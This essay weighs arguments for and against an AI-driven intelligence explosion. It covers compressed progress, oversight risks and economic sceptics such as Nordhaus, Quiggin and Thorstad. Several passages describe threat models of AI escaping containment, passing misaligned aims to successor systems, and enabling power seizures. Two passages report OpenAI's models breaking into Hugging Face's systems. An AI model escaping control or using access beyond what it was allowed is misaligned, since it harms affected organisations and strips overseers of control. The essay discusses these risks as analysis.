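In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse try to isolate the effects of speed. They ask readers to imagine that everything people discovered, built and fought over between 1925 and 2025 had happened in the ten years after 1925.

On that calendar, the Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the United States drops the bomb on Hiroshima three months later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Astronauts reach the Moon in mid-1929, less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. As European empires break up, thirty countries gain independence and write constitutions within a year.

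If the Cuban missile crisis had unfolded ten times faster, it would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum, and Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, would have had less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Many of the president's advisers at first wanted an air strike on Cuba, and he settled on a naval blockade after about five days of argument. At the faster pace, he would have had twelve hours. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took part in the negotiations and later wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

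The danger comes from what MacAskill and Moorhouse call asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up and human deliberation does not. If every process sped up equally, including thought and conversation, the same history would happen faster. They say asymmetric acceleration is equivalent to technology advancing at its historical pace while everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. During the Covid-19 pandemic, American regulators met to consider the first vaccine almost a month after its trial results, possibly because the law required them to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

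The compressed century makes the asymmetry look more clear-cut than it would be, because it also speeds up much physical work. The Manhattan Project spent most of its money on industrial plants for producing uranium and plutonium, and faster thinking alone would not have built them in three months. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect acceleration to be greatest in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller where progress depends on slow or expensive experiments, as in drug development. Even so, they think that once AI matches human researchers, a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, because total AI research effort would grow far faster than human research effort.

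They do not argue that such a decade would be worse than a century of ordinary progress. It would bring cures and wealth sooner, as well as weapons, and AI advisers might help people decide faster. But people would still have to understand the advice and agree on what to do, and they might face some of the hardest decisions before any AI adviser was good enough to trust.

### Three ways an intelligence explosion would add to the danger

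The most detailed recent argument about speed comes from 22 researchers, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. Their paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), argues that such an explosion would raise the risks of advanced AI in three ways.

AI capabilities could grow faster than society can adapt. Dangers that people might otherwise have had a decade to prepare for would arrive almost together, and governments would have less time to agree to slow down or give up a technology. The effect varies between fields. In computer security, both sides work mainly with software, so AI that speeds up finding weaknesses can also speed up repairing them, although organizations may still be slow to install the repairs. Defense is harder in biology. AI could speed up the design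 of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads from person to person, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient.

Covid-19 suggests that designing vaccines faster might help little in a pandemic. Moderna designed its vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but the American public didn't begin to receive it until December. Instant design would have saved at most two days out of eleven months. An infection that doubles every five days grows from one case to about a million in a hundred days. To keep up with that spread, governments would have to prepare before an outbreak, for example with spare factories and better air filtration.

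This mismatch can appear whenever a threat develops faster than the response to it, even without an intelligence explosion. Joy feared something similar in 2000 from genetic engineering alone. An intelligence explosion would make the mismatch much worse by bringing many such threats at once. The order in which capabilities and safeguards arrive also matters, because a model that can help design a pathogen might appear before there are adequate safeguards against its misuse.

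Acceleration can also weaken human oversight. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems and gradually lose the expertise to recognize them. The shift to AI-led research can be quick. The share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% five months later. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how to make AI a reliable overseer of other AI. A system with different aims from its makers could pass its faults on to the successor it helps to build. It could also escape containment, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. In the extreme case, Chan and colleagues write, the loss of control could end in human extinction.

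Oversight depends on how much of the research people hand over to AI, so it could fail even if AI improved at a steady rate. An intelligence explosion would make oversight harder because each new system would arrive before people had finished examining the last one.

The remaining danger is that whoever controls the most advanced AI could escape the usual checks on power. Courts, rival companies and foreign governments can restrain a powerful actor only while it can't vastly outthink them. A state with a modest military lead might turn it into a decisive one during an intelligence explosion, and a rival that saw this coming would have a reason to attack first, much as in Bostrom's second type of vulnerability. A small group with secret access to a powerful system might use it to manipulate the people who make important decisions. In the longer run, automation could make it easier to seize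 a government, because a coup normally needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and fewer people could refuse if machines did their jobs.

The risk of a sudden, decisive lead is the part of the argument that depends most on an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models are about four months behind the best closed ones, a fairly small gap at the present pace. If progress became ten times faster and the delay stayed at four months, the gap would contain more than three years of advances at today's rate. By contrast, automating the jobs of soldiers and officials could undermine checks on power over decades without an intelligence explosion.

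Chan and colleagues concede that the effects might be milder. AI could surpass people in mathematics or hacking long before it surpassed them in general, which would give society more time. Even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation would still take time. These points apply mainly to dangers that need a very rapid advance across many fields. They are less reassuring about a pathogen, since a few designs and a small laboratory might be enough to make one.

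AI could also speed up safety research and help governments respond. New capabilities could spread quickly enough to stop anyone from gaining a decisive lead, and the world might become more stable if the advances favoured defenders. Much of this depends on how people choose to use the technology. A company that automates its research could put most of the extra effort into safety, but competition gives it a strong reason to put that effort into building the next model.

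## The case that no singularity is coming

Sceptics doubt that machines can keep improving machines for long enough to transform the world. They think that optimists and pessimists about acceleration, who both assume this, are mistaken about growth. Some sceptics accept that AI may come to match people, but doubt that its progress will keep speeding itself up for long, or that it will speed up growth in the rest of the economy.

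### The growth that a singularity requires

David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) breaks the idea into three parts. The general intelligence of self-improving machines has to grow, the growth has to accelerate, and it has to continue until machines are so far beyond people that the course of history changes. Some advocates set that last threshold at 100 to 1,000 times the human level, and the philosopher David Chalmers imagines a machine as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse.

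Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that machines can have general intelligence and may approach the human level, but he objects to the assumed speed of growth. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Even doubling every two years, it would take twenty. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains a much faster, hyperbolic model, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months. World population was still growing hyperbolically in 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to it that reached infinity in 2026, but the actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion.

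Thorstad thinks claims of such unusual growth need very strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect a slowdown. One is that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. American regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. He argues that handing the research to AI would not solve this, because the difficulty lies in the problem rather than the researcher.

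Bottlenecks are another reason to doubt that a singularity is coming. If programmers make nine-tenths of a program's work instantaneous, the remaining tenth takes as long as before, so the whole program runs only ten times faster. Better hardware also requires mines, factories and power stations, which nobody can speed up a thousandfold overnight. Chips are approaching physical limits too, because their parts are only about ten atoms across and they produce too much heat to carry away.

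Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil-reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power brought roughly linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

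Defenders of the singularity hypothesis have good replies to some of these arguments. The chess and Go results depend on the scale used to measure progress. Both games use Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, so a player who gains 400 points a decade multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about ten each decade. This progress is linear in rating points but exponential in odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, but the choice of measure is partly a matter of convention.

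The bottleneck argument also leaves room for a tenfold speed-up, which is all that MacAskill and Moorhouse need for their century of progress in a decade. Thorstad's claim about ideas concerns what a fixed amount of research yields, but AI could enormously increase the amount of research. Progress would still accelerate if the research workforce grew fast enough to more than offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas (if r is above 1).

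These replies support forecasts of a short, sharp acceleration much better than forecasts of growth through several orders of magnitude, where even a mild loss of productivity compounds over many rounds of improvement.

### Thorstad's answers to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers defends the intelligence explosion with a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If this is true, each generation improves on the last by at least as much as the last improved on its own predecessor. His evidence is that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important.

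Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it shows nothing about the hundredth round of improvement. He also points out that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so intelligence and design ability do not rise together as neatly as the thesis requires.

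Bostrom's defence is more detailed, and it comes with an equation:

rate of improvement = design effort ÷ difficulty

Suppose a machine does its own design work, so that effort rises in proportion to its intelligence, I. If the difficulty of improving it stays constant, growth is exponential (φ = 1), and if difficulty falls as 1/I, growth is hyperbolic (φ = 2). But if difficulty rises in proportion to I, it cancels the added effort and growth is linear.

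The argument therefore depends on how difficult it is to improve AI systems, and Bostrom used Moore's law to argue that this difficulty falls. He supposed that the capacity of AI systems had doubled about every 18 months while people put in roughly constant effort. Thorstad thinks both assumptions are wrong. The doubling was in hardware, which is a poor measure of intelligence, and the effort grew so much that by 2014 it took about eighteen times as much research as in 1971 to keep Moore's law going. He says the history, read correctly, suggests that difficulty rises.

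Bostrom also suggested ways progress might become easy for a while. Programmers could simplify a computer copy of a brain after making the first one, a system could read the whole Library of Congress, or a single insight could complete the design. Thorstad finds the first two plausible but thinks they would bring too little progress to reach superintelligence, and he sees no evidence for the third.

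This is a strong case against Bostrom's model. It is a weaker case that an explosion will not happen, because refuting two arguments for it doesn't rule out a better one. Thorstad mostly claims only that the hypothesis lacks support, but he also writes that its falsity "should be uncontroversial", which goes further than his argument.

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi calls it baseless to expect AI smarter than people by 2030, because nobody can state exactly which operations a machine would carry out to build a smarter one. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that by the same reasoning it would be baseless to expect any invention before knowing how to make it. The history of AI supports Häggström, because engineers built language models by training them on examples and could not have written down beforehand the operations those models perform.

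If Thorstad is right about growth, some arguments for existential risk survive, but they need more support. Slower progress gives rivals time to catch up and the public time to react, which makes it harder to see how one system could take control of the world. Anyone who argues for existential risk without assuming an intelligence explosion also has to explain how a machine without godlike abilities could kill or permanently disempower everyone, and why people should act now instead of leaving the problem to a richer and better-informed generation.

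### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Better computing would not necessarily speed up the whole economy. William Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, notes that consumers still need food, however much they love their iPhones. Producing almost anything takes labour, energy and materials as well as information, so the effect of cheap computing depends on how easily it can replace those other inputs.

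The elasticity of substitution measures how easily producers can replace other inputs with computers. When it is above one and computers get cheaper, producers switch to them so heavily that computers take a growing share of total costs. In Nordhaus's model, growth then accelerates without limit, because computers help produce more computers. When it is below one, the scarce inputs hold production back, and further improvements in computing eventually stop mattering.

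Nordhaus simulated an economy to see how long this would take, assuming a constant workforce, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that becomes 10% more productive every year. Growth became extremely fast after about 70 years. Workers' share of income fell towards zero, yet their wages were rising 200% a year by year 80, because even a tiny share of so large an economy was worth a great deal.

He defined the singularity as the time when growth passes 20% a year and looked for signs of its approach in American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

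| Expected sign | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Elasticity close to one | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Growth peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Owners of capital get a rising share of income | Up nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about a century away |
| Capital grows faster than output | The ratio fell slowly after 1960 | Negative |
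| Computers, software and other information capital become a larger share of all capital | Slow rise | Positive, but more than a century away |
| Official statistics are missing a productivity boom | No sign of one in industries that use information technology | Negative |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was "not near". His results are good evidence that no boom was under way, but weaker evidence of when one might start. He estimated that the singularity was a century or more away by extending slow trends at their existing pace, while the theory he was testing predicts that the pace will rise. His data also end before modern language models. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* objected that he relied on a fairly short run of data and a very particular model of technological change.

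Later models make the conditions for runaway growth look less demanding. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), firms accumulate both data and machines. Accumulating either alone produces only finite growth, but accumulating both makes output infinite in finite time, even without Nordhaus's assumption that capital easily replaces labour. The result doesn't show whether the model's assumptions describe a real economy.

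Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab now repeats the exercise every month in *Tracking the economic singularity*, which keeps three of Nordhaus's six signs and adds others, including interest rates and electricity generation. It drops the ratio of capital to output, because in an automated economy each machine might produce so much that the ratio would fall. In July 2026 the lab rated two of its twelve indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral. The two strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, were continuing trends that began well before the AI boom. Growth in output and productivity, where a singularity would have to appear, showed no break.

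### Quiggin's knife-edge

The Australian economist John Quiggin approached a similar question from the demand side. *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), written while he was reviewing Kurzweil, accepts that computing might become a thousand times cheaper in twenty years and describes two possible results. Computers might go on doing mostly the same things at almost no cost, and so stop contributing to growth. Or they might take over one activity after another, as they had with photography and music, and each new industry would begin to improve at the speed of Moore's law. Quiggin noted that when communications went digital around 1990, technical progress there jumped from 4 or 5% a year to 70%.

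Which result occurs depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, a measure of how much more of it people buy as the price falls. Take a price that halves ten times, a fall of 1,024-fold, and an economy of fixed size that starts out spending 5% of its income on computing. If the elasticity is constant,

new share = 5% × 1,024^(elasticity − 1)

| Elasticity | Computing bought | Share of the economy |
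|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 256 times as much | 1.25% |
| 1 | 1,024 times as much | 5% |
| 1.2 | 4,096 times as much | 20% |

People use vastly more computing in every row. At an elasticity of 0.8, the extra use doesn't make up for the lower price, so computing becomes a cheap convenience with a shrinking share of the economy. At 1.2, the extra use more than makes up for the lower price, and the share grows. Under the formula it would reach 100% after about twelve more halvings of the price, so the elasticity would have to fall before then. The share stays the same only when the elasticity is exactly one, which is why Quiggin called that case a knife-edge.

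He thought the true figure was slightly above one but might stay close to it. In weather forecasting, for example, each equal improvement requires multiplying the computing power, so cheaper computing brings only steady gains. If most problems are like that, the economy could stay near that threshold for a long time.

In a comment on Quiggin's *Singularity review repost* (2012), the economist JW Mason found a flaw in the evidence. If a new computer is twice as good as an old one, statisticians count it as two computers. When people spend the same amount as before, the official price halves, the official quantity doubles, and the measured elasticity is one whatever the true value. Mason noted that between 2001 and 2011 the official quantity of computers in the United States rose by 133% while their dollar value rose by just 3%. He took this as a sign that computing was becoming a free good.

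Quiggin was less dismissive than most of Kurzweil's critics. He wrote that even a small chance of explosive growth would greatly change the expected return on investments and "would be worth planning for". On October 19, 2026, he republished the review as *The Singularity has been postponed*, under the line "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". He gave no new evidence for the 20-year figure in the new introduction. He said he had been reading a current debate on AI and growth and realized that he had sketched the relevant analysis in 2005.

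Six weeks later he was less definite. In a new introduction to *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), he wrote that if superintelligent agents became a reality, they would grow so fast that AI took over the economy. Otherwise AI might transform fields such as coding and mathematics but leave most others largely unaffected, and investors would then lose most of the money they had put into data centres. He found the second outcome slightly more plausible because spending on AI use seemed to be levelling off, "but no one can tell for sure".

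Those investors are betting on high elasticity. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025 and were due to spend about twice that in 2026. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter calculate that these firms are acting as though a boom could raise productivity in the AI sector 2.7-fold. That would be a very large gain for one industry, but far short of a singularity.

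The knife-edge is most useful for a technology that keeps doing the same kind of work at a lower price. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) uses similar reasoning to argue that even free software would give output only a limited boost, because software makes up about 2% of the American economy. But AI that can do a lawyer's or an engineer's job competes with paid labor, and wages are more than half of national income. Demand could then become much more elastic than the history of computing suggests.

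### S-curves

Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, makes a more general objection in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). He argues that nothing in nature grows exponentially for ever, and that what looks like exponential growth is the early part of an S-curve.

People find the levelling-off hard to see coming because an S-curve starts out almost identical to an exponential. On the standard S-curve, the percentage by which growth falls below a pure exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. At 1% of the ceiling, the curve is 1% below the exponential, which no forecaster could detect in ordinary data. At 10% it is 10% below, and by the time it is half the exponential, it is already halfway to the ceiling. Modis concluded that once a curve begins to depart visibly from the exponential, only about another tenfold growth remains.

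Modis's principle rules out literally infinite growth, which few people expected. It can't be used to predict when growth will slow, because data from the early part of the curve fit a low ceiling and a high one equally well. Kurzweil's law already allows for S-curves in single technologies, so Modis's argument works only if the whole succession of these curves levels off soon. A ceiling a thousand times above today's AI would be consistent with his principle and still allow all the outcomes that optimists and pessimists predict.

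### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) are more sceptical about AI's effects than about its abilities. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a new species with a will of its own. They expect the effects to take decades because it takes time to invent a method, turn it into a reliable product and reorganize work around it. For example, factories gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned the buildings and the work to suit the motors.

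In September 2025 they restated the thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* and announced a book for 2027. They stressed that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They also said that readers who had adopted the thesis because they were disappointed with GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, might have misunderstood it. The thesis doesn't depend on models ceasing to improve, so the quality of a new model is weak evidence for or against it.

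### Capability and adoption in 2025 and 2026

Models improved very quickly at freelance work. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its new model scored 41.3%, about twice the score of the next best model in its comparison.

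Progress in mathematics was faster still. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard problems, was about 5% when the research group Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the test saturated. In November, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

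These results cannot settle the argument over curves, because no score can exceed 100% and scores on every benchmark therefore follow something like an S-curve. FrontierMath scores flattened because the problems ran out. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that superhuman AI is as distant as fusion power, at least in mathematics. They also weaken any argument that the slowing of Moore's law implies a slowing of AI. They do not contradict Thorstad's main claim, because he granted that AI might reach the human level and denied only that it would quickly go far beyond it.

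Business use has grown much more slowly. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), although the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. That is fast adoption for a technology that most people first encountered in late 2022, but the use is often shallow. Workers used generative AI for 5.7% of all working hours in mid-2025, up from 4.1% in late 2024, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*.

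The effect on profits and output is even smaller. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies that reported any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. The economist Servaas Storm cites a survey of 6,000 firms in four countries in which about 80% saw no measurable effect on employment or productivity over three years.

Economists disagree about whether national statistics already show productivity gains from AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimated that American productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade, and saw the start of a "harvest" after years of investment (Fortune, 2026). CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* attributes almost all of the rise to other causes. Output per hour can rise because firms buy more machines or use existing ones more intensively.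 After removing both effects, CSIS found growth of 0.07% in the year to early 2026. In July 2026, Brynjolfsson's own lab still rated productivity growth as neutral.

The sceptics' best-supported claim is therefore that a large jump in AI capability has not yet produced a large jump in economic output, and may take many years to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this pattern, and Nordhaus's distinction between computing and everything else helps explain it. Thorstad is also still right that nobody has shown that self-improvement can continue through several orders of magnitude. The sceptics' claims about what AI cannot do, or cannot do soon, have held up worst.

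Slow adoption is much less reassuring about AI research itself, because an AI company can use a model to help build the next one without waiting for hospitals and banks to reorganize. Anthropic already does this with Claude.

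## The case against speculating about far-off technology, and the replies

Thorstad, Nordhaus and the other sceptics dispute how fast technology will grow. Another group of critics thinks that elaborate pictures of future technology mislead people however fast technology grows, even when they are meant as warnings. These critics developed much of their case in the 2000s, in debates about nanotechnology, which then attracted many of the hopes and fears that AI attracts now.

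### How an "if" becomes a "then"

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) described a faulty step that he found throughout these debates. A writer begins a sentence by supposing that some technology might become possible. By the end of the sentence, the writer treats it as being on its way and asks what society must do about it now, although nothing has made it more likely.

In one example, Nordmann accepts that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. He objects to a shortened version, in which anyone who doubts that research can soon deliver immortality is complicit in murder. The original assumes the treatment exists, while the shortened version obliges people to support the research today, however unlikely it is to succeed. Marc Andreessen's later charge that slowing AI down is a form of murder has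 the same problem, because it counts the lives AI might save as if the cures were certain.

Another example comes from the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces. In 2002 paralysed patients could spell out words on a screen at 2 bits a minute, and by 2006 at 40 bits, or about five letters, a minute. The minutes suggested that at "a similar rate of progress" they might match the speed of natural speech by 2020. But adding 38 bits every four years would give only about four words a minute in 2020, while multiplying by twenty every four years would reach 150 words a minute, a normal speaking speed, by about 2013.

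In 2023 researchers at Stanford University reported that a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly could communicate at 62 words a minute through implanted electrodes. The workshop's date was therefore too early, but its hope was less fanciful than Nordmann thought. He was more justified in distinguishing such devices from machines that read thoughts, since the Stanford implant detected the woman's attempts to move her mouth.

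Nordmann also argues that ethical concern is scarce, so worrying about remote technologies leaves less for present ones. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, complained that ethicists were debating the privacy of thoughts while largely overlooking deep-brain stimulation, which doctors already used to treat Parkinson's disease and which could change a patient's mood or even personality. Neither work measured how much attention remote topics took from present ones, and later survey experiments on AI warnings found little sign of such distraction.

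Nordmann and Rip attributed the bias towards remote topics to a technology's most visionary promoters, who are the first to invite ethical debate because an ethicist's worries make the technology's power seem more credible. The bias persisted in the debate on human enhancement, where Schick (2014), in *Lessons for the Future?*, found that few of the technologies discussed had advanced far enough to raise the questions ethicists were asking.

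Nordmann thinks some concern about the future is justified. He approves of how people approached global warming. They first checked that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, and he notes that nobody was calling for an ethics of life in an underwater world.

### Popper and Horner on predicting knowledge

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, argued more generally in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history, as far as it depends on new knowledge. New knowledge strongly affects history, he reasoned, and nobody can scientifically predict what people will come to know, because anyone who could describe a future discovery would already have made it.

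Popper's argument is convincing about the content of discoveries but much less so about their pace or effects. Chipmakers planned around Moore's law for decades without knowing how they would build each new generation. Kurzweil's curves for the price of computing are therefore less vulnerable to the argument than his forecast that nanobots would defeat engineered viruses in the 2020s. Popper also allowed predictions of what would follow under stated conditions, and many warnings take that form. If future knowledge is unpredictable, sceptics cannot be sure that superhuman AI is far away either.

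David Sanford Horner, who writes on computer ethics, goes further than Popper. In *Googling the Future*, he calls technological forecasting "essentially fraudulent" and argues that it fails for logical reasons that better methods cannot fix. He objects that Kurzweil writes about what "will" happen, without even a cautionary "may". In Horner's view, this treats history as if it obeyed a law and devalues people's ability to choose which technologies they want.

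Horner gives three reasons in *Nanoethics* why forecasts fail. Nobody can assemble complete information about a technology that affects society in many ways. Technologies often produce the opposite of what their designers intended. And a prediction can change the events it describes, which Popper called the Oedipus effect, after the legend in which a prophecy helps cause what it foretells.

Horner acknowledges some awkward objections, including the millennium bug. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Programmers predicted the failures and fixed much of the software in time because the cause was already in the code and no new discovery was needed. Critics also say that Horner moves from "we can't know everything" to "we can know nothing", and his claim about logic seems too strong, since some forecasts succeed.

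Horner is more persuasive when he separates three questions: whether something could happen, whether it should, and whether it will. Kurzweil's dates are predictions about what will happen. A warning often needs to show only that something could happen, so much of Horner's case against prophecy does not apply to warnings.

### Whose interests the visions serve

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, a former existential-risk researcher, object to these visions because of who benefits from them. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance people, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, traces the drive to build human-level AI to twentieth-century eugenics. It accuses the movement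 of using the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability.

In the transcript of Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru calls the ideology "a secular religion that aligns very well with large corporations". She says that under it, billionaires are supposed to save humanity and can treat discrimination in their own factories as minor. She contrasts OpenAI's promises of utopia with the Kenyan workers who filtered ChatGPT's output, one of whom said he lost his family because of five months of the work. Gebru and Torres make the same criticism of predictions of apocalypse, because both utopian and apocalyptic visions make the companies' product seem immensely powerful and its builders indispensable.

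In March 2023, more than a thousand people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, replied that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, such as exploited labour and mass data theft. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and be accountable for what their systems produce. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). This fits the criticism fairly well, since a general statement about extinction commits a company to nothing. But Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, also signed it.

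A forecaster's interests are a good reason to check a forecast closely, but they don't prove it false. Companies may gain from making their products sound powerful, but they would lose heavily if governments believed the warnings and stopped the work.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan also objects that the label covers people who want opposite things. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks delay causes deaths. Brennan concedes that the people grouped under the label share many assumptions, but thinks the main disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is factual. Someone who expects AI to threaten extinction within thirty years doesn't need an unusual philosophy to worry about it.

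Torres also makes alarming forecasts. Brennan quotes Torres as writing that, at the current rate of technological development, a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if", and that people should slow or completely halt innovation. This is at least as sweeping as many of the warnings Torres criticizes. Brennan adds that a halt would also harm people, because premature babies and many disabled people depend on technology to survive. Gebru's demands for disclosure and liability are easier to defend, and people can support them without deciding whether the distant warnings are true.

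### Roache's defence of speculation

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that the objection to speculation was a distraction. She argued that ethicists should work on whatever protects or produces the most value, which may not be a current or even a likely problem. If ethicists avoided speculative cases, she said, scientists would get no ethical guidance while they could still change the direction of their research, and ethicists would have to give up some of their most important work.

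Her argument relies on how severe an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. Suppose one danger is certain to kill 10,000 people and another has a 1% chance of killing 100 million. The second has an expected toll of a million deaths, a hundred times that of the first, but ethicists who consider only certain dangers would overlook it.

Nordmann and Rip answered that this ignores the time that studying remote dangers takes away from other dangers. But Roache's approach can account for that lost time if someone can estimate the probabilities. If the 1% in the example were one in a million, the expected toll would fall to 100 and the certain danger would deserve the attention. For many remote technologies, nobody can tell which figure is closer to the truth, and this is a more serious problem for Roache than the shortage of time.

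An opinion piece for the Oxford Martin School suggests, as a compromise, that the more ethicists have to guess about a technology, the more they should keep to theory and avoid practical recommendations. Nordmann could accept that, since he is happy to discuss immortality as a thought experiment about what people want from life, as long as nobody mistakes it for foresight.

### When the "if" is close

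Nordmann suggested that people can recognize a reasonable extrapolation by checking, for example, whether it supports research that somebody is already funding. In 2007 he treated the extrapolation to human-level AI as unreasonable. Bostrom had written that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI rested on "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Nordmann accused him of concluding that both outcomes were equally probable because neither was certain. But in the passage that Nordmann quotes, Bostrom asked only that people consider the possibility.

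Human-level AI now easily passes Nordmann's test, since several companies are spending heavily with the stated aim of building it. The question of how to contain a model that can break into another company's systems is no longer hypothetical, since OpenAI's models have done it.

Nordmann's objection still applies to the later steps of a scenario. Suppose a warning depends on four steps: AI automates research, progress then explodes, the resulting system escapes control, and it overpowers everyone. If each step has a 70% chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole sequence has a chance of about 24%. A reader who correctly judges each step likely may therefore make the mistake of thinking the ending is likely too. But a 24% chance of catastrophe would be more than enough to justify Roache's concern. Optimistic scenarios need the same treatment, because human-level AI would not by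 itself show that a cure for ageing was near.

### Jonas and Dupuy on the uses of fear

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, the philosopher Hans Jonas defended the "heuristics of fear", the use of fear to find out what matters. He argued that people often recognize what they value only when they imagine losing it, so thinking about a disaster can show them what to protect.

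Jonas also argued that when forecasts conflict and the stakes are high enough, people should give the bad prognosis more weight than the good one. Evolution works in small steps and can withstand many mistakes, he reasoned, but technology takes large steps quickly, and people can't undo some of the results. They can often obtain a missed benefit later, but they can't reverse their own extinction. Horner regards ignorance of the future as a reason to stop forecasting, while Jonas saw it as a reason for caution and thought even an uncertain forecast of disaster could be enough to act on.

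The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy built on Jonas in the early 2000s. He thought people often know a catastrophe is possible without really believing it, and so do nothing. His remedy was to speak of the catastrophe as though it were already fixed in the future, so that people would act to prevent it. Jonas had expressed the same aim in a line quoted by the Claremont Review of Books: "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". Dupuy's purpose in making such a forecast is to produce the Oedipus effect, which Horner lists among the reasons forecasts fail.

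Dupuy wants people to drop the "if", which is deliberately close to the step that Nordmann condemns. This also creates a paradox. If the disaster were certain, prevention would be pointless, and if listeners know that the prophet hopes to be wrong, they may stop believing the prophecy. Dupuy tries to resolve this by leaving an element of chance in the foretold future, so that the disaster remains possible however well people prepare.

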